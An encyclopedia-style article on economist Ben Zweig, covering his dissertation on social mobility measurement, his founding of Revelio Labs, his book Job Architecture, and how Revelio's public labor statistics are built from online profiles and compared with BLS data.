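# Ben Zweig: labor economist, co-founder of Revelio Labs and adjunct professor at NYU Stern

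## From a doctorate on social mobility to IBM and Revelio Labs

Ben Zweig is a labor economist, the chief executive and co-founder of Revelio Labs, and an adjunct professor at New York University's Stern School of Business. Revelio Labs, a New York company, uses public online profiles and job postings to estimate who works where and in what job. Economists use its figures because they show hiring, departures and the mix of jobs at individual companies, which companies rarely publish. WRDS, the Wharton School's data service for academic researchers, offers the figures to universities. Zweig told the podcast host Brett, in *Unveiling Labor Market Insights*, that journalists want the figures as evidence for their stories and get them free because press coverage spreads the company's name.

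### The dissertation and the trouble with income bands

Zweig's 2018 CV lists a bachelor's degree in economics and accounting and then a master's in risk management, both from Queens College, part of the City University of New York (CUNY), followed by a doctorate in economics at the CUNY Graduate Center from 2010 to 2015. He also worked as a lecturer during his studies, and by 2016 he had taught 29 classes at Columbia, Yeshiva University and CUNY.

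Zweig wrote his dissertation, *Essays on the Economics and Methodology of Social Mobility* (2015), with the economist Wim Vijverberg as his adviser. It consists of three essays. Social mobility is movement up or down the economic ladder, between parents and children or within one person's life.

The first essay compares mobility between generations in Black and white households. Its method is nonparametric, meaning that it does not assume the relationship between parents' and children's earnings has a particular shape. Zweig splits mobility into components. Expected mobility, in the usual statistical sense, is the average move from a given starting point, and idiosyncratic mobility is the scatter of individual families around that average. White households had more expected mobility, and Black households had more idiosyncratic mobility. The gap in expected mobility was wider at the high end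 of the earnings distribution. Black households also showed much higher persistence overall, which is the tendency of children to end up where their parents were. High scatter and high persistence can coexist because the average outcome can track the parents' position closely while individual children land far above or below it.

The second essay, whose title on the CV begins *The Dangers of Discretization*, is about method. To discretize is to divide a continuous scale into bands. Economists who study mobility often do this with income to build a transition matrix. They sort parents into bands, commonly fifths, sort the grown children the same way, and calculate what share of the children from each parental band ended up in each of the children's bands. Researchers then compare the matrices of two groups, such as Black and white families. In the abstract, Zweig warns that discretizing biases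 these comparisons and can lead to misleading conclusions, and in the essay he proposes a correction.

An example with invented numbers shows one way this can happen. All families are ranked by income from 0 to 100, and the bottom band runs from 0 to 20. One group of parents in that band is at rank 15 and another is at rank 5, and every child in both groups ends up 10 ranks above their parents. Children in the first group reach rank 25 and leave the bottom band, while children in the second reach rank 15 and remain in it. The matrix gives an escape rate of 100 percent for the first group and zero for the second, although both climbed the same distance.

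The same arithmetic applies to real groups, which are spread across a band. If the band ends at rank *w*, a child who starts at rank *x* and rises *d* ranks gets out only if *x* > *w* − *d*. With *w* at 20 and *d* at 10, only children who start above rank 10 get out. If 70 percent of one group's bottom-band families are above rank 10 and only 30 percent of the other's are, the escape rates will be 70 and 30 percent, even though every child again climbed the same distance. A child who climbs less can even count as upwardly mobile when one who climbs more does not, as when the first goes from 15 to 21 and the second from 5 to 19.

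Narrower bands help because families in the same band then start closer together, but each band also holds fewer families, so the estimates get noisier. Bhattacharya and Mazumder (2011), in *A nonparametric analysis of black–white differences in intergenerational income mobility*, used the traditional transition probabilities and then introduced a measure that needs no bands, the probability that an adult child's relative position exceeds the parents'. In the illustration that probability is 100 percent for both groups, which is correct if the question is whether the children rose. It doesn't measure how far they rose, so a gain of one rank counts as much as a gain of thirty.

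Bands make sense when what matters is whether a family gets above a particular line, such as the income at which it stops qualifying for aid. In that case, the move from 15 to 25 does differ from the move from 5 to 15, and there is nothing to correct. The bias arises when someone treats crossing a line as a measure of how far the family moved.

In the third essay, Zweig studies how household consumption changes from year to year rather than between generations. Data that track the same households over time are scarce, so he pooled the surveys that do this from the World Bank's Living Standards Measurement program. He asked how economy-wide shocks affect different households, and he measured falls in consumption per head (which he calls vulnerability) separately from rises (adaptability). This let him look at whether factors such as education or household size do more to prevent a fall than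 to bring about a rise, or the reverse.

### A hedge fund, then IBM

From 2012 to 2015, while he was a student, Zweig also worked as a data scientist at the Twin Lakes Global Emerging Markets Strategy Fund, a New York hedge fund with a portfolio of high-yield sovereign debt. These bonds pay more interest because investors consider the governments that issue them more likely to default. He built predictive models and simulations to manage the portfolio. He also built statistical arbitrage models, which are used to find prices that have moved out of their usual relation to each other and to bet on their return. His 2014 working paper on default premia and growth is on a related subject.

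At the fund, he was lastingly impressed by the Bloomberg terminal, a subscription system that gives traders market prices, news and company accounts in a standard form. Everyone in the industry had one, he recalled in The Strategy Skills Podcast's *NYU Stern's Prof on How AI Is Rewriting the Future of Work*, so everyone had data that somebody else had cleaned and organized. He did not want to stay in finance, partly because he would wake up nervous about his portfolio and partly because he thought an economist ought to see how companies make actual goods and services.

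IBM hired him in February 2015 as a senior data scientist in its Chief Analytics Office in Armonk, New York, and made him a managing data scientist in March 2016, a post he held until May 2018. The office was an internal consultancy whose data scientists, most of them with doctorates, advised IBM's business units on how to perform better. Some teams worked on sales, others with the partners who sell IBM's products. Zweig eventually ran his team, which worked on workforce analytics, the statistical study of a company's employees to guide hiring, pay and staffing.

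He said in The Victory Podcast's *Ben Zweig on Labor Markets, Job Architecture & The Future of Work* (2025) that on his first day, the vice president in charge told him people accounted for 75 percent of IBM's expenses and were "the least understood part of the business". IBM had about 400,000 employees at the time. His team worked on retraining, retention, promotion, where to put offices and how to find recruits. In 2017 he wrote an IBM white paper, *Forecasting Labor Demand by Skill in a Services Business*. Such forecasts matter a great deal to any company that sells its employees' time to clients. If it can't foresee which skills next year's contracts will require, it ends up paying some specialists to wait while it turns down work because it lacks others.

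Zweig thinks IBM was probably ahead of other large companies in all this, but still surprisingly backward. His judgment deserves some caution, because he worked there and now sells a remedy for the problem he describes. But the complaint that led him to leave is more specific and easier to assess.

### Why he started a company

His team could see only IBM's personnel records, not those of rivals such as Oracle or Accenture. That was a limitation because, as Zweig puts it, strategy comes down to how a company differs from its rivals. Suppose 12 percent of a company's engineers quit in a year. That is a bad sign if competitors lose 6 percent, but a good one if they lose 20.

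His second complaint was about waste. At events for workforce analysts in New York, he kept meeting people from other companies who were working on the same projects as he was, in more or less the same way. He began to wonder whether one organization could do the groundwork once for all of them.

The raw material, he realized, was already public. An employee's title, employer and start date sit in the company's human resources (HR) database, and very often on the employee's LinkedIn profile too. Someone who collected enough profiles could approximate the records of a company that had never agreed to share them. Turning millions of such free-text profiles into consistent records was another matter, and Zweig credits early experiments with word2vec, a technique that represents words as lists of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. (On The Victory Podcast he calls it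 the first large language model and dates it to 2014. Researchers at Google published it in 2013, and most people in the field keep that name for the much larger models that came later.)

A rival's records are of little use unless the words in them mean the same thing at both companies, and job titles often do not. In *Solving the 'Tower of Babel' problem of data transparency for investors*, a book excerpt in Fortune, Zweig (2025) uses his own profession, economics, as an example. At IBM, economists wrote about large trends, such as how the geopolitical situation in China would affect mainframe exports. At Revelio Labs, they help clients make sense of the data and write articles for the company's newsletter. At Amazon, they forecast, test business policies and study the structure of markets, including how to set prices. An investor who only counted economists might decide that Revelio Labs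 spends too much on research, when a good part of that team's work is closer to customer service and marketing. The income bands in Zweig's dissertation raise a similar difficulty, because people in the same band can be in quite different positions that a comparison of bands misses. For jobs, his solution is a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories, which he builds from the activities that make up the work rather than from titles.

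### The comparison with the Bloomberg terminal

Zweig says he wants to build a Bloomberg terminal for labor data, and he argues for the company mostly by comparing labor markets with finance. He argues that about two thirds of economic output goes to labor and one third to capital (the usual textbook split), yet capital has a profession, accounting, to classify it and a science, finance, to allocate it, while people choose careers by asking an uncle. In Wellfound's *The Bloomberg Terminal for Labor*, an interview on a recruiting site, he adds that he expected to advance the science of labor markets faster with a company than in academia. He told Brett that his model was Peter Bernstein's *Capital Ideas*, a history of how mathematics and statistics replaced phone calls and personal connections in finance. He said somebody will one day write the same history for labor markets, and he would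 like to be in it.

The analogy with finance is inexact, partly because public companies in the United States must file annual and quarterly accounts in a prescribed form, while Zweig points out in the Fortune excerpt that no equally strict rules exist for reporting on their workforces. He also doubts that disclosure alone would do much good. If Meta reported that three quarters of its staff were engineers, outsiders would still not know what kind of engineers they were, or whether another company counted them the same way. A labor terminal therefore has to supply the common standard as well as the data, whereas regulators and accountants had already done much of that work in finance.

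The other difference is that a bond price records a trade, while an online profile records what a person chose to write, and some people write nothing. Zweig partly concedes this, saying that performance reviews will never be visible from outside a company and that reporting lines probably will not be either, at least not as the company sees them. He adds that outside data contain information an employer lacks, such as where people go after they quit.

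Better allocation of labor also raises an ethical objection. Kris Safarova, who hosts The Strategy Skills Podcast, asked Zweig whether it means going even further in treating people as a resource. Zweig accepted the word, saying that employees are paid because they are a factor of production. But he said work becomes depressing mainly when the person and the job do not match, so better matching should make people happier as well as more productive. That is plausible when workers have the information and use it to choose, but less obvious when it is held by employers or investors, who were the first to pay for the product.

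### The first two years

Sources differ on when Revelio Labs began. Zweig dates the idea to 2017, when he also started teaching at Stern. Gust's *Revelio Labs*, a listing on a site where startups look for funding, gives February 2018 as the founding date, three months before he left IBM according to his CV. He says he started around the middle of 2018. A second Gust listing, apparently older because it shows six employees instead of twelve, gives October 2018, and a Techweek profile from the following spring also dates the launch to that month. The dates are compatible if Zweig set up the company while still at IBM, went full time in the summer and had something to show by the autumn.

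Accounts differ on who founded Revelio Labs. Techweek names two founders, Zweig and Yedidya Gorsetman, who came from advertising, design and film. NYU Stern's *Recent alumnus Maxwell Gove (MBA '18), co-founder of Revelio Labs, is profiled* (2019) also calls Gove a co-founder, but Techweek does not mention him. Zweig told The Victory Podcast about one unnamed co-founder, who was not ready to quit his job and joined about a year and a half in.

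In the meantime he relied on interns. A former schoolmate who found placements for students in Columbia's data science master's program sent him four, and he wrote code with them every morning. He says he made his first regular hires only toward the end of 2019, so most of the six data scientists Techweek counted that April were probably interns. By then the company had four paying customers, had won a place in a startup program run by the British bank Barclays and the accelerator Techstars, and had reached the final four in the new-venture category of a Stern competition for entrepreneurs.

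Zweig calls this period one of "embarrassment minimization". The promise of a view into companies they had no connection with easily interested prospective clients, but Revelio Labs struggled to show them data without obvious errors.

### Customers and investors

Revelio Labs had planned to sell to HR departments, which knew little about companies other than their own, but its first buyers were hedge funds, private equity firms, venture capitalists and the research arms of brokerages. Zweig told Brett that the company "got sidetracked", and he gave reasons why investors were easier to sell to. Investors judge companies from outside, so they wanted data that offered an outside view. They also had conferences where data sellers could meet buyers. In a large corporation, the person who would use the product often cannot buy it, the person who decides may be two levels higher, and nobody has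 a budget for it.

He describes the two kinds of customer in medical terms. An investor needs only the diagnosis, and can then make a trade and walk away, while a company also has to treat the patient. In an example from the Fortune excerpt, a corporation announces that it means to lead in artificial intelligence or virtual reality but offers engineers in that field far less than the market rate. An investor who sees this in the workforce data may reasonably doubt that the corporation is serious.

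Zweig's favorite case of this kind concerns Meta. Revelio Labs and Bloomberg published an analysis reporting that Meta had almost stopped hiring people with virtual and augmented reality skills. Meta's communications staff disputed the numbers. Revelio's analysts reran the data in many different ways, found the same pattern each time and refused to retract. Zweig says Meta announced a couple of weeks later that it was curbing its hiring, which he regards as vindication. The announcement is fair evidence that the data reflected a real slowdown, but it was too general to settle whether the figures for those particular skills were right, and the story comes from one side of the dispute.

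Consulting firms came next because, like the investors, they need to understand companies whose systems they can't access. Academic researchers, staffing agencies and recruiters followed, and then HR departments, including specialists who set pay and those who study the outside market for talent.

The company raised money in two rounds. In July 2021 Revelio Labs (2021) announced $4.0 million in seed funding, a startup's first substantial sum from professional investors, at a valuation of $29 million. Barclays and K20 Fund led the round, and NYU Ventures also invested. The company said it would use the money to expand beyond investment management into corporate HR and strategy, where Zweig had meant to begin. In October 2022 Revelio Labs (2022) announced a $15 million Series A, the next and larger stage of funding, led by Elephant Partners. By then it had more than 150 clients, including governments.

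The two announcements give different amounts for the seed round. The second puts it at $4.5 million and says the company raised it less than a year earlier, though the two press releases are more than fourteen months apart. A late addition of half a million dollars would explain both discrepancies, but neither release mentions one. The title of the podcast episode with Brett gives the total raised as $19 million, which slightly favors the lower seed figure if that total wasn't rounded.

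In September 2025 Revelio Labs had 67 employees, most of them engineers, data scientists or economists, and barely had a sales department. Zweig admitted on The Victory Podcast that he had long assumed the best product would win without much selling, but was coming to believe the opposite. When he started, he feared that anyone could copy the idea. Seven years later, he worried instead about whether it could be done well, and competitors did not concern him at all.

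## Teaching at NYU Stern and the argument of Job Architecture

Zweig has taught almost without a break since he began his doctorate. In his CV, Zweig (2018) lists 29 classes that he taught before Stern, across twelve courses including introductory microeconomics, econometrics, labor economics, and money and banking. He joined Stern in August 2017 to teach Data Bootcamp, in which MBA students learn to analyze data with Python. NYU Stern's *Benjamin Zweig* lists him as an adjunct professor of economics.

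During the pandemic, Zweig began teaching The Future of Work, a course he gives once a year. In the spring 2026 syllabus, he complains that people debate the subject with "a surprising lack of data and rigor", so he divides the course into two segments. The first, "the science of work", ends in an exam. It begins with why firms exist, since people could in principle buy each piece of work from one another, and how firms bundle activities into jobs and unbundle them. It then covers taxonomies of occupations, activities and skills, the social side of work, why new technology can spread without raising measured productivity, and the choice unhappy workers face between quitting and complaining. The second segment covers current topics such as automation, gig work, globalization and the return to the office.

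For the class on taxonomies, the syllabus recommends O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and *Methodologies*, Revelio Labs' documentation of its own product. Zweig thus teaches the public standard while his company sells an alternative to it. All the readings are optional, though, and it would be odd for him to leave out the system he knows best.

Zweig told The Strategy Skills Podcast that the mood in class changes every year. His first class talked about remote work, the next about the Great Resignation, when unusually many Americans quit their jobs, and later ones about pay transparency and "quiet quitting", which means doing no more than the job requires. Then the main topic became AI. In the most recent class he noticed cynicism about employers, at a time when companies were dropping their diversity programs and few people were changing jobs. These are one teacher's impressions,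 and they follow the headlines closely, but they explain why he keeps the science apart from the topics, which age fast. The automation readings with dates in the 2026 syllabus are from September 2023, though the lectures may have moved on.

### From accounting to tasks

Zweig's book *Job Architecture*, which Wiley published on January 13, 2026, covers the science half of the course at length. Its three parts explain the theory of taxonomies, how to build them and how to use them, according to the table of contents at preigu, a German online shop. Independent reviews are scarce. bobmorris.biz's *Job Architecture*, a post on a reviewer's blog, calls the book "a brilliant achievement", but mostly summarizes it and doesn't test its argument. The book also supports a product, which Revelio Labs' *One language for every role, skill, and activity in your workforce* advertises as "Job Architecture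 as a Service". Several of the product's selling points (hierarchical, adaptable, mappable) are also on the book's list of what makes a taxonomy useful.

The argument starts with a comparison to accounting. In the ai:sight interview *Defining jobs in an AI era*, Zweig points to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets the categories that accountants in the United States use, so an investor can compare two companies' debts without asking what each means by debt. Labor has no such body, and each company invents its own categories or pays consultants, sometimes millions of dollars, to do it. Those categories go out of date with the next merger or new technology.

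Some outside evidence supports this. Since 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required public companies to disclose information about their workforces, but it has not given them a standard template. EnterpriseAM's *Rethinking job titles* reports that the law firm Gibson Dunn studied four years of these disclosures by large companies and found that they were not comparable.

Zweig argues that job titles are poor categories for work. One title can cover different work, as with the economists at IBM, Amazon and Revelio Labs. Different titles can also cover the same work. His slides, *Tracking the Evolution of Work* (Zweig, 2024), list "Software Development Engineer" among the common titles at Alphabet for a job that Apple often calls "Software Engineer". In one analysis at IBM, his team found that the best- and worst-performing groups had names that were practically synonyms.

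Before Zweig co-founded Revelio Labs, the National Academies had already warned in *The Changing Nature of Work* (1999) that broad occupational categories reveal little about how the work inside them is changing.

In Zweig's alternative, a job is a bundle of tasks, and an occupation is a cluster of similar jobs. Skills belong to a person, as do experience, interests and ambitions, and people use their skills to carry out tasks. Suppose a company hires someone for fifteen responsibilities. A year later, software does three of them, a change of strategy has made another pointless, and a colleague's departure has added two. Only a list of tasks shows how the job has changed, because the title is the same and the person's skills are roughly the same.

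The last, practical step is to sort the tens of millions of different job titles in public profiles, which no profession exists to do. Zweig thinks language models can do for labor what accountants do for capital. Like word2vec, the models give similar numbers to phrases with similar meanings, so a computer can group "maintain technical systems" with similar activities that are worded differently.

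### How far apart two jobs are

Once a job is a bundle of tasks, Zweig can write it as a list of shares that sum to one. Take an invented company where the tasks are analyzing data, writing reports and meeting clients. One of its economists divides the work (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and another (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The usual formula for the distance between them squares the difference in each share, adds the squares and takes the square root:

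√(0.5² + 0² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71

Now compare the first economist with a data scientist whose shares are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, so the distance is about 0.14. The two people with the same title are five times as far apart as the two with different titles. (The largest possible distance is 1.41, between two people who each do a single task and not the same one.)

This is a clear improvement on titles, but the simple formula treats all tasks as equally different. Someone who only writes Python is 1.41 away from someone who only writes Java, and also 1.41 away from someone who only draws blood. The language models help because they place the two kinds of programming close together.

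A list of tasks needs cut-offs of its own, and the distance also depends on how finely they divide the work. Suppose the company splits "analyzing data" into cleaning data and building models, and both economists spend half their analysis time on each. Their shares become (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.3, 0.6), and the distance falls from 0.71 to 0.61, although nobody's work has changed.

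Another question is where the shares come from. Revelio Labs learns about activities from job descriptions in résumés and online profiles and from the "responsibilities" sections of job postings. These texts rarely give the hours spent on each activity, and an impressive task that takes an afternoon may get more lines than one that takes up most of the week.

Zweig qualifies this himself. He told The Strategy Skills Podcast that a job is "not really just a bundle of tasks", because workers also decide what comes first, what depends on what and how their work fits with other people's. A list of shares omits this unless it includes coordination as a task, so two analysts could have identical shares even if one plans the project and the other follows the plan.

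### Can one taxonomy serve everyone?

Zweig grants that every cut-off discards information, which was also his complaint about income bands in his dissertation. He also grants that the right cut-off depends on the use. But if so, no single set of categories can be best for every company, and it becomes unclear what a universal taxonomy would be.

His answer is a tree of job categories. Revelio Labs measures how similar the activities behind different titles are, then merges the closest groups step by step, from 17,000 roles to 10 broad categories. A user can stop at any level, and the level can differ between branches. Zweig calls this "a custom cut of the tree" in the slides. A drug company might want a dozen kinds of biologist and one kind of software engineer, while Meta might want the reverse. In the book, according to bobmorris.biz, Zweig asks only for "some level of universality", along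 with flexibility and adaptability.

The companies therefore share the tree, but each can have different categories. If a chipmaker has four groups of hardware engineers and a bank has one, an analyst can merge the four and compare the totals, but only in as much detail as the bank's categories allow. Someone with access to the underlying data can make a more detailed comparison by dividing both workforces the same way. Revelio Labs also offers to define new job categories for a client. If one client groups its engineers by product and another by the kind of engineering they do, the groups overlap, and merging them won't make them match.

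The accounting analogy is weakest here. Accounting rules are public, and companies can read them before they draw up their accounts. Revelio Labs uses its own clustering algorithm, which keeps groups at the same level roughly equal in size, so a boundary can reflect how many roles a field has as well as how similar the work is. The company also advertises that its taxonomies evolve with the workforce. That keeps them current, but anyone comparing 2022 with 2026 needs the same version for both years. *Job Architecture* covers versioning, and a company could freeze its categories, but a standard for the whole economy would need someone with the authority to decide when the categories change.

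### The quarrel with O*NET

The United States already has a free public taxonomy, O*NET, that describes more than 900 occupations by their tasks. Zweig told ai:sight that virtually no companies use it, because it doesn't suit business purposes. He has also complained about its thin samples and pen-and-paper surveys.

Computer hardware engineers illustrate his point about business. O*NET OnLine puts them in a single category with 18 tasks, from designing processors to recommending equipment that controls dust. Their reported job titles include Physical Design Engineer and Field Service Engineer. That may be detailed enough for a student choosing a career, but a chipmaker would learn very little from putting thousands of its engineers in one category.

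O*NET's *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018) explains that the data should help users tell occupations apart but may miss smaller differences within an occupation across industries. The program has legal duties that no company has. The main federal law on job training uses the word "skill" more than 120 times, and O*NET is the government's main source of information on skills.

O*NET's makers have a better reply on the question of use. Their request to continue the surveys (O*NET, 2024) cites the many private companies that build on the database, and a web service that, as of April 2023, had more than 3,800 accounts and received about 20 million requests a month. Job boards, colleges and state agencies could account for much of that traffic, so it doesn't show that corporations organize their staff this way. Zweig is probably right about companies' internal job systems, but his remark is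 misleading if it suggests that businesses ignore O*NET.

His complaint about method is partly out of date. The example in O*NET's *Occupation Level Metadata* is an August 2025 survey of fire-prevention engineers, in which 22 of the 26 respondents answered online and four on paper. O*NET now also uses job postings, machine learning and language processing. But 26 people is a small basis for describing an occupation, and according to the 2024 request, response rates have declined among both employers and employees. Online profiles offer far more observations but have their own biases, and Revelio Labs relies on official occupation codes and statistics to correct for those biases.

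### Tasks or skills

Zweig disagrees more sharply with people who want to organize work by skills, which he calls a "huge mistake". He says AI automates tasks and doesn't have skills, so a company that plans only in terms of skills can't see what the technology will change.

The consulting firm Deloitte recommended the opposite in 2023, that companies define work by the skills it requires instead of by a fixed set of tasks. *Job Architecture is the Yellow Brick Road*, a page from Lightcast, which also sells labor market data, argues that skills are the stable basis for defining work because AI keeps changing the tasks.

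This argument has some merit, because a list of tasks goes out of date when the work changes, while someone who could write clearly last year still can. Listing skills also shows what people could do but currently don't. In a later study of 87 organizations, Deloitte describes a technology company that found nearly 40 percent of its employees had skills their jobs left unused, which a list of their current tasks would have missed. After the company opened an internal job market, the time to fill critical posts fell from 127 days to 47 within 18 months.

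The same study gives little support to the idea that skills can replace jobs altogether. It cites a Gartner poll of 80 HR leaders in which only 2 percent, which is one or two people, said they had adopted skills-based methods across all their processes. Deloitte also concludes that a clear job architecture is the foundation whatever a company is trying to achieve, and that some companies now combine skills with an analysis of tasks. (Deloitte advises companies on such projects and drew partly on its own clients, so its success stories are not a neutral sample.)

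The disagreement is therefore smaller than "huge mistake" suggests. Analysts can use tasks to see what a new technology changes and skills to help identify who could do the remaining work. Zweig includes skills in his own definition of a job architecture, and Revelio Labs uses the skills people list to help infer their occupations.

### Who moves the tasks

Breaking jobs into movable parts makes the worry about treating people as a resource more concrete. Zweig's general answer was that better matching makes people happier, and he told The Strategy Skills Podcast that he sympathizes with anyone who doesn't want to feel like "a widget". His remedy is for managers to give employees autonomy by saying what needs doing, letting them work out how, and rearranging jobs with them.

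But a taxonomy doesn't make a manager do any of this. The list that helps an employee hand over the dullest part of a job can just as well help an employer divide the job among lower-paid workers. In one of Deloitte's success stories, the hospital group Cleveland Clinic broke down the work of its medical assistants and moved most of the tasks to nonclinical staff or staff with lower credentials. An admiring article about Zweig's ideas in the magazine Success lists as a benefit that a company might need five hires instead of twenty.

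Workers could also use the categories. Zweig points out that children hear about doctors, lawyers and firefighters but not about program managers, and that better data could show people which jobs exist and where others with their background ended up. The book's chapter on employees and job seekers is about ten pages, compared with eighteen for the chapter on investors.

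## How Revelio Labs turns online profiles into employment statistics

On August 12, 2025, Revelio Labs announced Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS), a free set of monthly figures on the US labor market. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the official figures. According to USAFacts' *Ask an Analyst* (2026), President Trump publicly criticized the agency that August for revising its job numbers, then fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. His administration argued that such large revisions were evidence of manipulation. In *BLS revisions to payroll data are concerning* (2025), Michael Horrigan, head of the Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, rejected that charge but said the agency needed more resources.

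In Revelio Labs' announcement (2025), Zweig said the figures would be free because "trusted data on the macroeconomy should be a public good". Free figures also bring press coverage, which is why he doesn't charge journalists.

The BLS did have a problem unrelated to politics, as response rates were falling in the establishment survey, the source of its headline number of jobs added. Each month the agency asks about 120,000 businesses and government agencies how many people they have on their payrolls. In *Monthly Job Reports*, a March 2026 brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, the economist Chen Yeh puts the response rate at 42.6 percent in March 2025, down from 61 percent ten years earlier. Congress's auditor, the GAO, has recommended that the BLS publish an assessment of how nonresponse affects the survey.

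### From a profile to a worker

Revelio Labs published its first RPLS figures that September, estimating that the economy had added 50,000 jobs in August. *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025) explains how the company calculates these figures from profiles on LinkedIn and similar sites.

Revelio Labs first removes fake profiles, using a model to detect warning signs such as digits in a name, missing dates, very frequent job changes, or a number of connections that doesn't fit the person's seniority. Then it looks for people with more than one profile. Comparing 100 million profiles pair by pair would take about 5,000 trillion comparisons, so the company groups profiles that match on details such as name, education and work history, and compares only within each group. If two profiles are similar enough, it merges them.

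Next, Revelio Labs matches people to employers. One person writes "Bank of America" and another "BofA", and some name a subsidiary. Revelio links these names using web addresses, headquarters locations, founding years and commercial databases of corporate ownership. It then gives each employer an industry code, but publishes only broad sectors because the detailed codes contain more errors.

Occupations are harder to classify because job titles are so inconsistent. The company strips words such as "senior" from the title, and a language model called ModernBERT turns what remains into a list of numbers. The model does the same with the job description, the person's skills and earlier career, and what colleagues with the same title wrote about their work. The company averages these lists, giving more weight to the more informative ones. It also converts the occupations in O*NET into lists of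 numbers and assigns each job to the occupation with the most similar list. Zweig says virtually no companies use O*NET's taxonomy, but it would be hard to avoid here because anyone comparing RPLS with official figures needs the same categories in both.

The sample covers full-time and part-time workers in companies and government. It leaves out military personnel, interns, freelancers, the self-employed, full-time students and people on leave, as well as anyone whose employer has fewer than five observed profiles. About 104 million profiles remain, or 65 percent of the US workforce. The figures announced two weeks earlier were higher, at more than 150 million profiles and 85 percent. The exclusions may explain some of the difference.

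The five-profile minimum removes noise, but it mainly affects small businesses, which create jobs at an unusually high rate. According to Yeh's figures, businesses with fewer than ten employees have about a tenth of US jobs but have accounted for about a fifth of job creation since 1978.

### Changes that nobody has reported yet

Profiles lag behind job changes because people put off updating them, particularly after a layoff, and because the companies that collect profiles revisit each one only occasionally. Revelio Labs therefore has to predict the hires and departures that will appear once profiles have been updated and collected again.

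Revelio Labs' model learns from old snapshots of the data. Suppose a snapshot from early July 2024 shows 80 people leaving a group of employers in June, and one taken a year later shows 100 for that month. If this delay is typical, 120 visible departures in the latest month imply an eventual total of about 150. The real model also accounts for how the delay varies with the kind of job, the place, the industry and the size of the company, and it can allow for known events such as a mass layoff.

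This works as long as people update their profiles with the usual delay. It also means that the newest figure, which gets the most attention, relies most on prediction.

### How many workers one profile represents

Online profiles overrepresent white-collar workers, large companies and cities. To correct for this, Revelio Labs gives each profile a sampling weight, the number of workers it represents. If a share *p* of a group has profiles, the weight is 1/*p*. In the company's example, 25 percent of nurses in Vermont have profiles, so 100 observed nurses count as 400. For engineers in California, the share is 90 percent, so 100 observed engineers count as about 111.

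Revelio Labs estimates the share of workers who have online profiles by comparing its profile counts with outside employment data. For individual companies, it uses headcounts from sources such as a public company's annual report. For occupations, places and industries, it uses a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of employment and wages.

Weights that give the right number of nurses may still give the wrong number who quit. Suppose 100 nurses have profiles, 300 don't, and 2 of the 100 leave their jobs in a month. Weighting each profile by four gives an estimate of 8 departures. If the nurses without profiles quit at twice the rate, 12 of them leave and the true total is 14. The estimate is correct only if both groups quit at the same rate, which is a strong assumption when three quarters of an occupation's workers have no profile. A large weight also magnifies noise, because the estimate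 misses four departures whenever one nurse quits and forgets to update her profile.

For the same reason, covering 65 percent of workers doesn't make RPLS more accurate than the establishment survey, which covers about 27 percent. The BLS groups employers by state, industry and size and draws at random within each group. If it picks 2 employers out of 100, each gets a weight of 50, so the BLS knows the weights from how it drew the sample. (Nonresponse weakens this advantage, which is why the falling response rate matters.) People choose whether to join LinkedIn, so Revelio Labs has to estimate its weights, and it needs BLS data to do that.

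RPLS therefore can't replace official statistics, and Revelio Labs' web page *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS)* (2026) describes the figures as designed for use alongside those of the BLS. In the Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data*, a February 2026 brief, the economist Claudia Macaluso warns that private estimates lose their benchmark when official data are unavailable. A shutdown of a few weeks probably does little harm to the weights, because the mix of occupations changes slowly. A lasting decline in the quality of BLS data, which Revelio Labs cited as a danger when it launched RPLS, would be more serious.

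### From headcounts to monthly figures

Shops hire before Christmas every year, so Revelio Labs removes seasonal changes from its headcounts to avoid mistaking them for a boom. It splits each headcount series into a trend, a repeating seasonal pattern and a remainder, and subtracts the seasonal part. The number of jobs added is this month's adjusted headcount minus last month's.

The monthly change in jobs is a small difference between two very large numbers. For November 2026, RPLS showed a gain of 37,600 jobs in a total of 158.8 million, or 0.024 percent. Errors that affect both months equally cancel out. But if the estimated headcount drifted by 0.1 percent from one month to the next, the reported change would be off by about 159,000 jobs.

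The hiring rate is simpler:

hiring rate = hires over the last twelve months ÷ average headcount over the same twelve months

An employer that averages 1,000 workers and hires 20 a month for twelve months has a hiring rate of 240/1,000, or 24 percent. Moves within a company don't count. The attrition rate uses departures instead of hires. Using twelve months of data smooths out seasonal swings but hides recent changes. In November 2025, Revelio Labs began to publish monthly rates as well.

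Both rates are lower than in the BLS's survey of job turnover, which includes more seasonal and short-term work. Profiles also tend to miss people who retire or become unemployed and have no new job to announce. In both sources, hiring fell by roughly 30 percent between January 2022 and mid-2025, but the BLS figure had mostly leveled off by mid-2024, while Revelio's continued to fall. Revelio's data lean toward permanent professional jobs, so the difference may reflect weaker hiring for those jobs.

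RPLS also includes job openings and advertised salaries, which the company takes from job postings. Only 37 percent of the postings state a salary.

### What the correlation is worth

Revelio Labs' main evidence for its employment figures is their correlation with the establishment survey, on a scale where 1 would mean that the two series move in perfect step and 0 that they have no linear relation. The methodology gives this correlation as 0.80 for January 2021 to July 2025 and, elsewhere, as 0.74 without dates. Both values are much higher than the 0.31 correlation between the establishment survey and the BLS's own household survey.

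But a correlation over those years can look good for an uninteresting reason. Suppose that two series both average 500,000 new jobs a month during a boom and 100,000 during an equally long slowdown, and that each has its own random errors with a standard deviation of 100,000. The shared swing between 500,000 and 100,000 has a standard deviation of 200,000, so the expected correlation, in thousands, is

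200² ÷ (200² + 100²) = 0.80

Within the boom, or within the slowdown, the correlation is zero. The two series agree that the economy slowed and on nothing else.

The real series share a swing of this kind. Figures from the Economic Policy Institute's *Revelio and BLS employment data both show sharp slowdown in job growth* (2026) put the three-month average in August 2021 at 738,000 jobs a month for the BLS and 503,000 for Revelio. By August 2025 the averages were 11,000 and 6,000. (The institute's table has the two column headings the wrong way round.)

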